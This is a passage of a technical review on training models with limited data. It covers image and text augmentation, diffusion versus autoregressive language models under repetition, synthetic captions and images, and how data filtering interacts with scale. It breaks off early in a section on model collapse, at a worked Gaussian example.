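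Plain crops often scored higher than full augmentation on subjects that DINOv2's developers had not tuned for. Switching from full augmentation to plain crops raised the score from 80.0 to 82.5 on one set of chest X-rays and from 80.3 to 85.1 on traffic signs, but lowered it from 80.1 to 76.9 on logos.

Some of the earlier dependence on augmentation may have been due to tuning. When DINOv2 was trained on the million images with resized crops only, it reached 49.6 percent with settings meant for long runs on larger sets and 78.7 percent with settings meant for short runs on this set. Moutakanni and colleagues studied only one training method, and they could not explain a small gap that remained for the largest models.

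Even their simplest version keeps the crops, and later work supports the importance of cropping. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) trained DINO-style models on ImageNet and tested whether their features match the same part, such as a wing, across different pictures. Models trained on two large crops per image scored 31.2, close to the 32.0 reached with eight small crops added. The score fell to 20.1 when both views showed the same crop in different colours, and to 7.3 when the two crops came from different images of the same class. The small crops mattered more for classification, where accuracy fell from 79.1 to 72.4 percent without them.

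That study kept the colour changes because they are still necessary with so little data. *Growing to See* (2026) also keeps colour shifts, greyscale, blur and inversion in its DINOv3 training, which makes about 200 passes through ImageNet. But *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, the review of such models, calls DINOv2's reliance on hand-made augmentations an important limitation, partly because blur and colour shifts have no obvious equivalent for other kinds of data.

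### Altered copies of text

Replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence, so text has fewer safe alterations than images. A language model can still learn from damaged text if it has to predict the original words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several ways of doing this. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs or more on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The examples here use the sentence "prune apple trees in late winter":

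| Augmentation | Example | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | prune apple trees in late winter | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15 percent of tokens | prune ___ trees in late winter | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15 percent with random tokens | prune carpet trees in late winter | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the texts | winter late in trees apple prune | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle to the end in half of the texts | prune apple / late winter / trees in | 3.947 | 16 |
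| Predict one to five tokens ahead, all equally often | after "prune", predict "in" | 4.016 | 32 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, mostly one | after "prune", usually predict "apple" | 3.870 | 60 |

For validation, the model always predicted the next token of unaltered text. Random replacement may work better than hiding words because the model has to detect which words are wrong, whereas a gap is obvious.

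Training the model to predict further ahead helped only when the target was still usually the next token. In the version that helped, the probability of predicting i tokens ahead was proportional to e^(−(i−1)), so the target was the next token 64 percent of the time and the one after it 23 percent of the time. With equal probabilities, the target was the next token only 20 percent of the time, and there was no benefit.

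Combining augmentations could help or hurt. Replacing 15 percent of tokens while predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than no augmentation, probably because the replacements removed context needed to predict further ahead. With only 5 percent replaced and half the texts reversed, the combination gave the lowest loss of all, 3.805. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, this model averaged 42.9 percent on five benchmarks, against 41.0 percent for the model without augmentation. Such differences are noisy at this model size.

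Weight decay also reduces the harm from repetition, but all these runs used little of it (0.033). Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the best weight decay for limited data was 30 times the usual value. Stronger weight decay might therefore have produced part of the gain without any augmentation. The same doubt applies to a larger debate about diffusion models.

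### Diffusion models on limited data

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in gaps anywhere in a text:

1. Draw a masking rate r between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability r.
3. Predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

The training loss for a text is

(1/r) × Σ −ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

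where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by r compensates for having fewer predictions when r is small. To write a text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

The argument that diffusion training has augmentation built in is based on the number of ways to hide tokens in a text. A text of L tokens has 2^L possible patterns of hidden tokens, while an autoregressive model makes the same L predictions on it in every epoch. For a text of 20 tokens, that is about a million patterns compared with 20 predictions, so a diffusion model hardly ever trains on the same pattern twice.

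Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. With only enough compute to suit a single epoch, the autoregressive model had a far lower loss (7.07 against 10.65).

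They also fitted the effective-data formula from the earlier work on repeated text. The constant h, which sets how slowly repeats lose their value, came out at about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. A second fit gives the compute at which the two types are equal, for U unique tokens:

log₁₀ C = (log₁₀ U + 1.050) / 0.460

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 4.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 16,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule gives for that much text. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 150-fold. For a trillion tokens it would be about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, although that is a long extrapolation from 100 million. If the formula holds, diffusion starts to help at far less compute where text is very scarce, as in a small language or a specialist field, than it does for a developer with most of the web.

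The same reversal appeared in larger experiments. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion. After 480 epochs on one billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56 percent on HellaSwag and 33 percent on MMLU, compared with 41 and 29 percent for an autoregressive model. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive ones sooner when the models were larger, and later when the text was better or more of it was unique. The diffusion models eventually overfitted too, and they needed over 100 times as much training compute as the autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

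Researchers disagree about what causes the diffusion models' advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the variety of orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. In their tests, hiding tokens from an autoregressive model did not help, but training it on 16 different token orders brought its loss close to a diffusion model's. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10 percent of the input did help autoregressive models, though not enough to match diffusion models.

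Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, attribute the advantage to the hidden tokens alone. They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens:

| Model | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with tokens hidden as in diffusion | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, with weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 50.0 |
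| Autoregressive, with 10 percent dropout | 51.3 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Hiding tokens was enough to match diffusion here, perhaps because the masking rate varied from text to text between 0 and 1, whereas Ni and colleagues fixed it for each run. The last two rows pose the more serious challenge, because an ordinary model with stronger protection against memorisation beats diffusion, although the diffusion model was trained without that protection.

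Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave it to both. With 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters, the validation losses were:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The reported advantage of diffusion appears in the first row but not in the second. Models with 140 and 664 million parameters also ended with comparable losses. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from comparing diffusion with autoregressive models that had too little weight decay.

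This comparison is also slightly uneven. Xu and colleagues tuned several settings for the autoregressive models, but for the diffusion models they reused the weight decay and left the other settings at their defaults. The diffusion losses are upper bounds, because they average over random prediction orders that the model does not use when it generates text. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact loss for the order a model uses. On their fitted curves, this loss is about 2 percent below the bound at 10^20 FLOPs. If the gap were the same for Xu and colleagues' models, the diffusion loss would be about 3.41 instead of 3.48, level with the autoregressive model's.

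Diffusion also appears to need less compute when measured with the exact loss, in the case where fresh text is plentiful. An often-quoted estimate is that diffusion takes 16 times the compute of autoregressive training to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 17.8 with the upper bound and 12.8 with the exact loss. Newer designs, which write a text in short blocks from left to right, reduced the ratio to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of four, though smaller blocks also bring the model closer to predicting one token at a time.

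Random masking still adds something to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each text twice per step, once intact and once with hidden tokens:

loss = loss on intact text + λ × loss on masked text

where λ sets the weight of the second part. This lowered validation loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion (from 3.347 to 3.317), and it helped with every random seed. They estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. That is a useful gain for a developer with spare compute, and it does not require a new kind of model.

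### Generated captions

Developers of image-text models can keep an image and replace its caption. Alt-text from the web is often vague or wrong, and a captioning model can describe what the image shows. For example, it might replace the caption "home" with "a bare apple tree beside a wooden ladder", making a pair that a filter would have dropped useful for training.

Xpeng's *TuringViT* report measures the effect. Its developers had several models write captions for web images, checked them for errors, and kept the best one for each image. In one series of tests they trained for 10 epochs on 25 million pairs, first with web captions and then with generated ones:

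| Zero-shot test | Web captions (percent) | Generated captions (percent) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.6 | 64.8 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photos, same classes) | 49.2 | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 41.8 | 52.6 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 66.8 | 78.3 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen to be difficult) | 45.6 | 57.2 | 11.6 |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles) | 36.6 | 53.7 | 17.1 |
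| Average | 49.4 | 60.7 | 11.3 |

The gains are largest where ordinary photos help least. Later steps in the same series added images in varied resolutions, which raised the average to 73.5, and then image augmentation, which raised it to 74.4. Filtering out a fifth of the pairs raised it to 76.8, so filtering still helped even with generated captions.

All six tests measure how well the model recognises objects, which are what a captioning model describes best. The finished model also scored higher than Google's SigLIP2 at matching images with captions (79.4 against 76.7 on average). Its developers credit their captions, but the two models differ in many other ways. The captioning models had learned from large image-text datasets, so part of the gain is knowledge passed on from them.

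Generated captions can also be repetitive. A captioning model tends to produce likely wording, so it may describe thousands of different photos as "a tree in a garden". It also leaves out details that the picture cannot show, such as the variety of apple and the name of the village, which a gardener's alt-text might include.

Repeated wording directly harms CLIP training, where the model has to pick each image's own caption from a batch. If k images in the batch have the same caption, the model assigns all k copies equal probability, so the correct one gets at most 1/k. The loss on that image is then at least ln k, which is 0.69 for two identical captions and 2.3 for ten, however well the model encodes the image. Training also pushes the image away from the other copies of its caption, even though they describe it correctly.

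*TuringViT* counters this by asking for several kinds of caption, some about objects and others about attributes, scenes or relations. To choose among them, it ranks each candidate by

score = distinctiveness + α × information in the wording

where distinctiveness is lower for captions that fit many images, and α balances the two parts. This penalises "a tree in a garden", but it cannot restore the name of the village. Keeping the original alt-text alongside the generated caption would preserve such details, at the price of keeping its errors too.

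### Generated training images

Developers can also generate training images. Suppose a gardening company wants a model that recognises apple diseases and has 1,000 labelled photos. It uses an image generator to make 10,000 pictures of diseased leaves and trains the model on both sets. If accuracy rises, people would usually conclude that synthetic images work as training data.

However, the generator learned what diseased leaves look like from real images, often billions of them, and some of those probably show the same diseases. The company could have searched that collection and trained on the 10,000 closest matches. Comparing the generated pictures only with the original 1,000 photos doesn't separate the benefit of access to the generator's large training set from the benefit of generating new images from it. Comparing them with retrieved real images isolates the benefit of generation.

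*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared generated images with real images retrieved from the generator's training data and found that the retrieved images performed better. This is plausible, because a generated picture of a leaf can have the wrong number of veins or the wrong shape of spot, while a retrieved photo shows a real leaf. Synthetic images may still help in some cases, but an improvement over a small starting set is weak evidence for using them when the generator's real training images are available.

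A generator's training images are often unavailable because the company keeps them secret, the collection is too large to download, or privacy rules prevent its use. Generated images are then a practical way to draw on what the generator has learned. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* also suggests generating combinations that the training set lacks. For example, a generator trained on images of a certain leaf disease on pears and of healthy leaves from a rare apple variety might produce a picture of the disease on that apple. Searching the training set could not retrieve such a photo, but someone would still have to check that the disease looks like that on an apple leaf.

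## Scaling studies: does filtering still help with more compute?

Developers can stretch a limited supply of data by rephrasing or augmenting it, or by filtering out less of it. A stricter filter raises average quality, but the model then has to repeat the remaining data more often, and each additional repeat helps less. The best filter may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

### Pruning labelled images

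Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether carefully selecting training examples could make an image classifier's error fall faster as data is added. Error usually falls so slowly that going from 3 to 2 percent can take ten times as many examples.

Their theory uses a perceptron, a very simple model that classifies examples by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. A "teacher" perceptron supplies the correct labels, and a student has to recover its boundary:

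1. Train a probe student briefly on all the examples.
2. Measure how far each example lies from the probe's boundary. Examples close to it are hard, and distant ones are easy.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, either the hardest or the easiest.
4. Train a new student to completion on those.

Keeping the easy examples works better when data are scarce, because the student still has to learn roughly where the boundary is. When data are abundant, the easy examples are redundant and the hard ones carry more information. The same pattern appeared in a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photos.

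If f stays fixed while the dataset grows, pruning makes error fall quickly at first, but the decline then slows to its usual rate. To keep the advantage, a developer has to prune more strictly as the dataset grows, which requires an accurate ranking of the examples. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

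Real rankings were less useful than the ideal one. On ImageNet, the best methods could remove about 20 percent of the images without lowering accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by such rankings generally fails when it keeps 30 percent of the data or less, and cites evidence that most of these methods do worse than random selection.

Sorscher's team recommends stricter selection as the amount of data grows, while most of the studies below recommend looser selection as compute grows. These recommendations are compatible because a larger pool lets a developer select more strictly without repeating data, but training longer on the same pool means more repetition.

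### Image-text filters in longer training runs

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained CLIP models on 32 to 640 million samples, counting repeats, from DataComp's fixed pool of 128 million image-text pairs. A filter like LAION's, which keeps about 10 percent of this pool, raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points at 128 million samples. The gain shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the full pool.

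The best cut-off on the CLIP score also became looser as the number of samples grew. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed.

To predict the best cut-off, the researchers fitted a scaling law in which data lose value with each pass. For a single pass, the error after n samples is

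y = a × n^b + d

where a and d are constants and b is negative. The further b is below zero, the more useful the data. After k earlier passes, b shrinks to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, counted in passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. With an illustrative half-life of four passes, the best tenth would fall to −0.11 in its fourth pass and −0.09 in its fifth. Unseen pairs from the fourth-best tenth would then be more useful. The fitted curves crossed at about this point.

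For a mixture of several such groups, the law averages their b values and lengthens their half-lives, since a larger set gives CLIP more distinct pairs to compare. Goyal and colleagues could therefore predict the result of a mixture without training on it. For ImageNet accuracy, they predicted that the best choice was the top 10 percent up to 100 million samples, the top 20 percent between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. Actual training runs agreed well with the curves.

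This is good evidence for loosening a filter as training gets longer, but weaker evidence for dropping it. Training on the unfiltered pool overtook training on one strictly filtered subset, but the best option at the largest budget still discarded 60 to 70 percent of the pairs. The researchers also warn that unfiltered data may take longer to overtake filtered data in a larger pool, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

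How the effect of filtering changes with scale seems to depend more on repeated data than on compute itself. Nait Saada and colleagues varied a text classifier's cut-off across model sizes and training lengths, using enough text to avoid repeats, and found no clear trend in the best cut-off.

### Repeating well-filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off for language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared DCLM's dataset with the larger RefinedWeb-style dataset it was filtered from. DCLM's classifier keeps roughly the top 10 percent of that data, so ten passes through the smaller set use about as much compute as one pass through the larger.

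The result depended on weight decay, the technique that keeps parameters small. This table shows scores on the 22-task index for models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM data:

| Passes | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
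| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the higher weight decay, ten passes through the DCLM data beat a single pass through the larger set at several compute budgets. The researchers suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. Strict filtering was also more effective when models trained on more tokens per parameter.

They also tried repeating individual documents according to quality. They drew 138 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model from a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM data that included duplicates. The model scored 34.1 with the sample as it was, 40.4 when they removed the duplicates and repeated the best documents equally, about three times each, and 41.2 when they let the number of copies rise with quality, up to five. The last difference is small, but varying the number of copies lets a developer favour good pages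 without an all-or-nothing cut-off.

If data are much scarcer than compute, however, Fang and colleagues expect a few passes through the larger set to beat many passes through the smaller one.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, asked the same question about German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text instead of trillions. They built classifiers for coherence, information value and educational quality, and applied them to the 496 million German documents in FineWeb2. About 5 percent passed all three. The researchers then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each:

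| Training data | Unique tokens | Passes | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's strict selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The last row shows that strictness alone does not help. For models with a billion parameters, the threefold filter's lead over the random sample was slightly larger, at 5.1 points. In the smaller model, the lead persisted after 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes. Some of the benchmarks use school science questions, which suit an educational filter, but scores on tests of everyday text rose as well.

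If its documents have the same average length as those in the random sample, the whole German pool holds about 385 billion tokens, so even the longest run on random text covered only about half of it. The study supports strict filtering at these budgets, but it did not test budgets large enough to exhaust the looser dataset too.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues went past that stage. They compared the lowest loss that each dataset could give at any model size and training length they could afford. Their text came from the pool behind DCLM, which holds 240 trillion tokens of web text from before 2023. For the main experiment, they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters:

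| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
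| DCLM | RefinedWeb documents that also pass deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They tuned the weight decay and measured the average loss on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. All three are cleaner than the pool, so testing on them should, if anything, favour filtering.

At the smallest compute budgets, training on the unfiltered sample gave worse results than using any of the five filters. With 15 million parameters, the model still did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than with any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. With 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filters after enough training, and with 1 billion it did so sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample reached the lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37.

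Including even the 72 percent of tokens that the English filter discards improved the prediction of English text. The unfiltered sample also still did better than the DCLM-filtered data when the researchers increased the latter from 14 million to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, so the small amount of data alone doesn't explain the DCLM filter's worse result. Scores on three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

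### How much junk a model can absorb

The same researchers then added two kinds of junk to the sample. One was 10,000 made-up "words" of three to eight random letters, strung together at random. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Random letters and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The harm from random letters shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with shuffled pages than without them. The exception was a version trained on eight times as much shuffled text as real text, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling.

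A shuffled page about apple trees still contains "prune", "winter" and "buds" close together, so a model can learn that these words belong to the same subject. The shuffled pages also added information because they came from outside the original sample. The random letters are therefore a better test of whether junk does harm.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle junk separately from good text. They prove a version of this for a linear model that learns several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. If the data contain ρ independent patterns of strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and the model has room for r of them, its lowest possible error is

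noise + σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

A small model cannot learn every pattern, so strong patterns in junk can displace weaker ones in good text. Once r reaches ρ, the junk no longer hurts performance. The proof assumes unlimited data and junk that can be recognised from the input.

False statements in ordinary prose do not meet that condition. If many pages said to prune apple trees in May, the model would learn it. For this case, the researchers derive the gain from a filter as

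−ln( p + (1 − p) × w/c )

where p is the share of relevant text that gives the correct answer, and w and c are the shares of wrong and correct text that pass the filter. If p is 0.95 and the filter passes half of the correct text and a tenth of the wrong text, the loss falls by 0.04. A very strict filter that happened to pass 1 percent of the correct text and 2 percent of the wrong text would raise it by 0.05.

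A brief check suggests that p is high on the web. The researchers searched the pool for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, though most pages did neither. The check covered only subjects with distinctive keywords.

### The forecast for the whole web

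To see whether the result might hold for a full web crawl, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with RefinedWeb's filter on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they found the crossing point, the shortest training run on unfiltered text that beats the best result with the filter. These are approximate values for the 1-billion-parameter model:

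| Size of the sample | Passes needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large thus needs about 150 times as much training. If the model stays too small, it needs so many passes that it overfits before completing them. The 80-million-parameter model had a crossing point on the smallest sample but none on the largest. Larger models need fewer passes, plausibly because they overfit sooner to the small filtered set. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also notes this tendency to overfit sooner in earlier studies.

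For the forecast, the researchers tried two rules linking model size to training length: 600 training tokens per parameter, and four passes through the pool. For each model size, they estimated the pool size at which unfiltered text would start to beat filtered text, and calculated the training compute at that point. They then fitted a line to the logarithms of pool size and compute, and extended it to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Under both rules, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at that pool size near 10^30 FLOPs.

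The two rules agree on the compute but differ tenfold on the size of the model, which makes their agreement less reassuring. At 10^30 FLOPs, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the pool, while four passes imply about 170 trillion parameters. The target pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Each line has at most five points, one per model size, and some of the underlying crossing points are extrapolated from shorter runs.

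Even if the forecast is right, it applies to a compute budget far larger than today's. The researchers estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, based on a 2025 model, and cite a projection of 10^29 by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

Mohri and colleagues also list conditions that their experiments leave out, including the many duplicates in the full web pool. A small random sample contains few. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33 percent of one version of DCLM's data and 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this would change their conclusion, since they repeat the data anyway. But they repeat all of it evenly, whereas some web pages are copied far more than others, and concentrated repetition does more harm. The unfiltered pool might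 therefore still need deduplication.

The pool also predates most AI-written web text, whose effect on the comparison is unknown. All the models were dense. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and found that they overfit more to repeated data. In its experiments, unfiltered text without repeats beat strictly filtered text with many repeats, consistent with the forecast. But it concludes that a moderate filter with some repetition is probably better than either.

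Finally, the experiments cover only pretraining and give every document the same weight. Developers usually train further on selected data after pretraining, which might compensate for unfiltered pretraining data or might depend on that data having been filtered. Sampling better pages more often might also improve results from the unfiltered pool.

### A better model or a faster one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two benefits of data curation. Acceleration means reaching the same performance with less training data, and advancement means raising the best performance a model can reach. A comparison at one fixed budget cannot separate them, because either would give the model higher performance partway through training.

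They argue that filtering can help only if the training data differ from the target, which is the data on which the developer judges the model. Training on an entire pool minimises the average loss on that pool, so no selection can achieve a lower target loss if the target has the same make-up. When the two differ, selecting training data closer to the target may lower the final loss.

To estimate the difference before curating anything, they train one model on the uncurated data. For selection from a single pool, their diagnostic is

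Δ = | (T − S) − (T_ref − S_ref) |

where T is the model's loss on the target and S its loss on the training data. T_ref and S_ref are the losses of a reference model that did not train on those data. Subtracting them corrects for a target that is simply harder to predict. If the trained model has losses of 2.9 and 2.5 and the reference model 3.1 and 3.0, Δ is 0.3.

In one test, the researchers continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on web pages about mathematics. The selection methods kept 60 percent of 5 billion tokens, using one of two targets: more pages from the same collection (Δ = 0.016) or a set of mathematical problems with solutions (Δ = 0.158). The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

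| Training data | Target from the same collection | Target of worked problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 billion tokens | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Random 3 billion | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Selected with RHO-1 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Selected with BLADE | 17.5 | 31.3 |

RHO-1 and BLADE both use the target to choose data, and they brought large gains only when the target differed from the pool. When the researchers gradually changed the target from web pages to worked problems, BLADE's gain over using all the data grew from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

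An experiment on mixing seven sources of text found both temporary and lasting gains. When the target matched the even mix, one method was ahead by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but its lead had vanished by the end. When the target was Common Crawl text and training used only the other six sources, every optimised mix kept a large lead, finishing with a perplexity of 40 to 41, compared with 49 for the even mix.

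A gain that lasts to the end of a run might have faded if training had continued. A Δ near zero also does not prove that the two datasets match, since different datasets can have similar average losses.

### What still divides the studies

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once one counts how often each model went through its data:

| Comparison | Passes through the stricter set | Passes through the looser set | Better result |
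|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 12.6 billion parameters | 10 | 1 | Stricter |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, 350 million parameters | 7.2 | about 0.5 | Stricter |
| Goyal and colleagues, LAION-style filter or none | about 35 | about 3.5 | About equal |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion parameters and a 10-billion-token pool | the best number found | over 10 | Looser |

Strict filters performed better while the larger dataset still contained text that the model had not seen or had rarely seen. They lost this advantage when training repeated even the larger dataset several times. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a broader selection worked better with small data pools, while quality mattered more with large ones.

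The studies still disagree on whether filtering can improve the final model. Raw web text differs from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, so Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that a filter could have produced a lasting gain in the experiments with unfiltered text. However, none of the five filters did. One explanation is that the argument applies to unlimited data, while a real filter also discards information the model could have used. Another is that a large enough model learns both clean and messy text, so the mismatch does little harm.

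Wang and colleagues' own results give some support to the second explanation. With Common Crawl as the target, their best-tested mixing method reduced loss (converted from perplexity) by about 0.20 for a 160-million-parameter model and 0.14 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the gain would eventually disappear.

The choice of filters matters as well. Mohri and colleagues tested five existing filters, and even the loosest removes half the tokens, so a filter that drops only the worst tenth might still beat no filter. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) supports using more precise filters, having found that a careful selection from middle-rated web pages gave lower losses on reasoning and code than the usual top-rated pages at every compute budget tested. Methods that clean or rewrite pages weaken the trade-off further.

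Fitted curves cannot yet show whether filtering still helps with more compute. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web data. The best version depended on scale and on whether compute, data or model size was the limit. But the fitted minimum loss for several filtered versions was only 0.05 to 0.50, which is far too low for ordinary English, while it was about 1.4 for their synthetic datasets. The far ends of such curves are therefore unreliable.

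For a developer choosing a filter now, the size of the available data pool matters more than the forecast for the whole web. With a 10-billion-token pool and a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text began to outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb's method at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest runs. Developers working with a small language or a specialist archive may reach that point and should test looser filters, while those who can draw on most of the English web are still far from it.

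## Theory and simulation of model collapse

In most of the experiments on synthetic text, including Kang and colleagues' single-round mixtures, one generator wrote text for one new model. If that model then writes training data for another, its mistakes can carry over and accumulate. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can result over several rounds. Developers might cause it by deliberately reusing a model's output or by accidentally collecting web pages that earlier models wrote.

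Researchers study it with a loop:

1. Train the first model on real data.
2. Generate a new dataset with the latest model.
3. Train a new model on that dataset, with or without some real data.
4. Return to step 2.

Each new model is one generation. Much of the disagreement about collapse concerns step 3, because the outcome depends on how much real data each generation receives.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

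The simplest case uses a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. Suppose the apples in an orchard have a mean diameter of 80 millimetres and a variance of 100, so the standard deviation is 10 millimetres. Each generation draws n diameters from the current distribution and fits a new one to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

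where x̄ is the average of the sample. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean μ does. The squared distances from μ split into two parts:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n × (x̄ − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of nσ² and the last term one of σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum in the estimate. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, and after t generations it is

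E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ₀²

With n = 100 and t = 100, the factor is 0.99^100 = 0.37, so the expected variance falls from 100 to 37. With 10,000 diameters per generation, it would fall only to 99.

The mean drifts too. Each generation moves it by a random amount with variance σ_t²/n, and after 100 generations it is typically about 8 millimetres from the true mean. The final model might describe apples that are all close to 88 millimetres.

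Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and the expected variance then stays at 100 forever. Most runs still collapse, because the errors multiply. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the variance. A few runs in which the variance grows very large keep the average up:

| Estimate of the variance | Expected variance after 100 generations | Variance in a typical (median) run |
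|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by n) | 37% of the original | about 13% |
| Unbiased (divide by n − 1) | 100% | about 36% |

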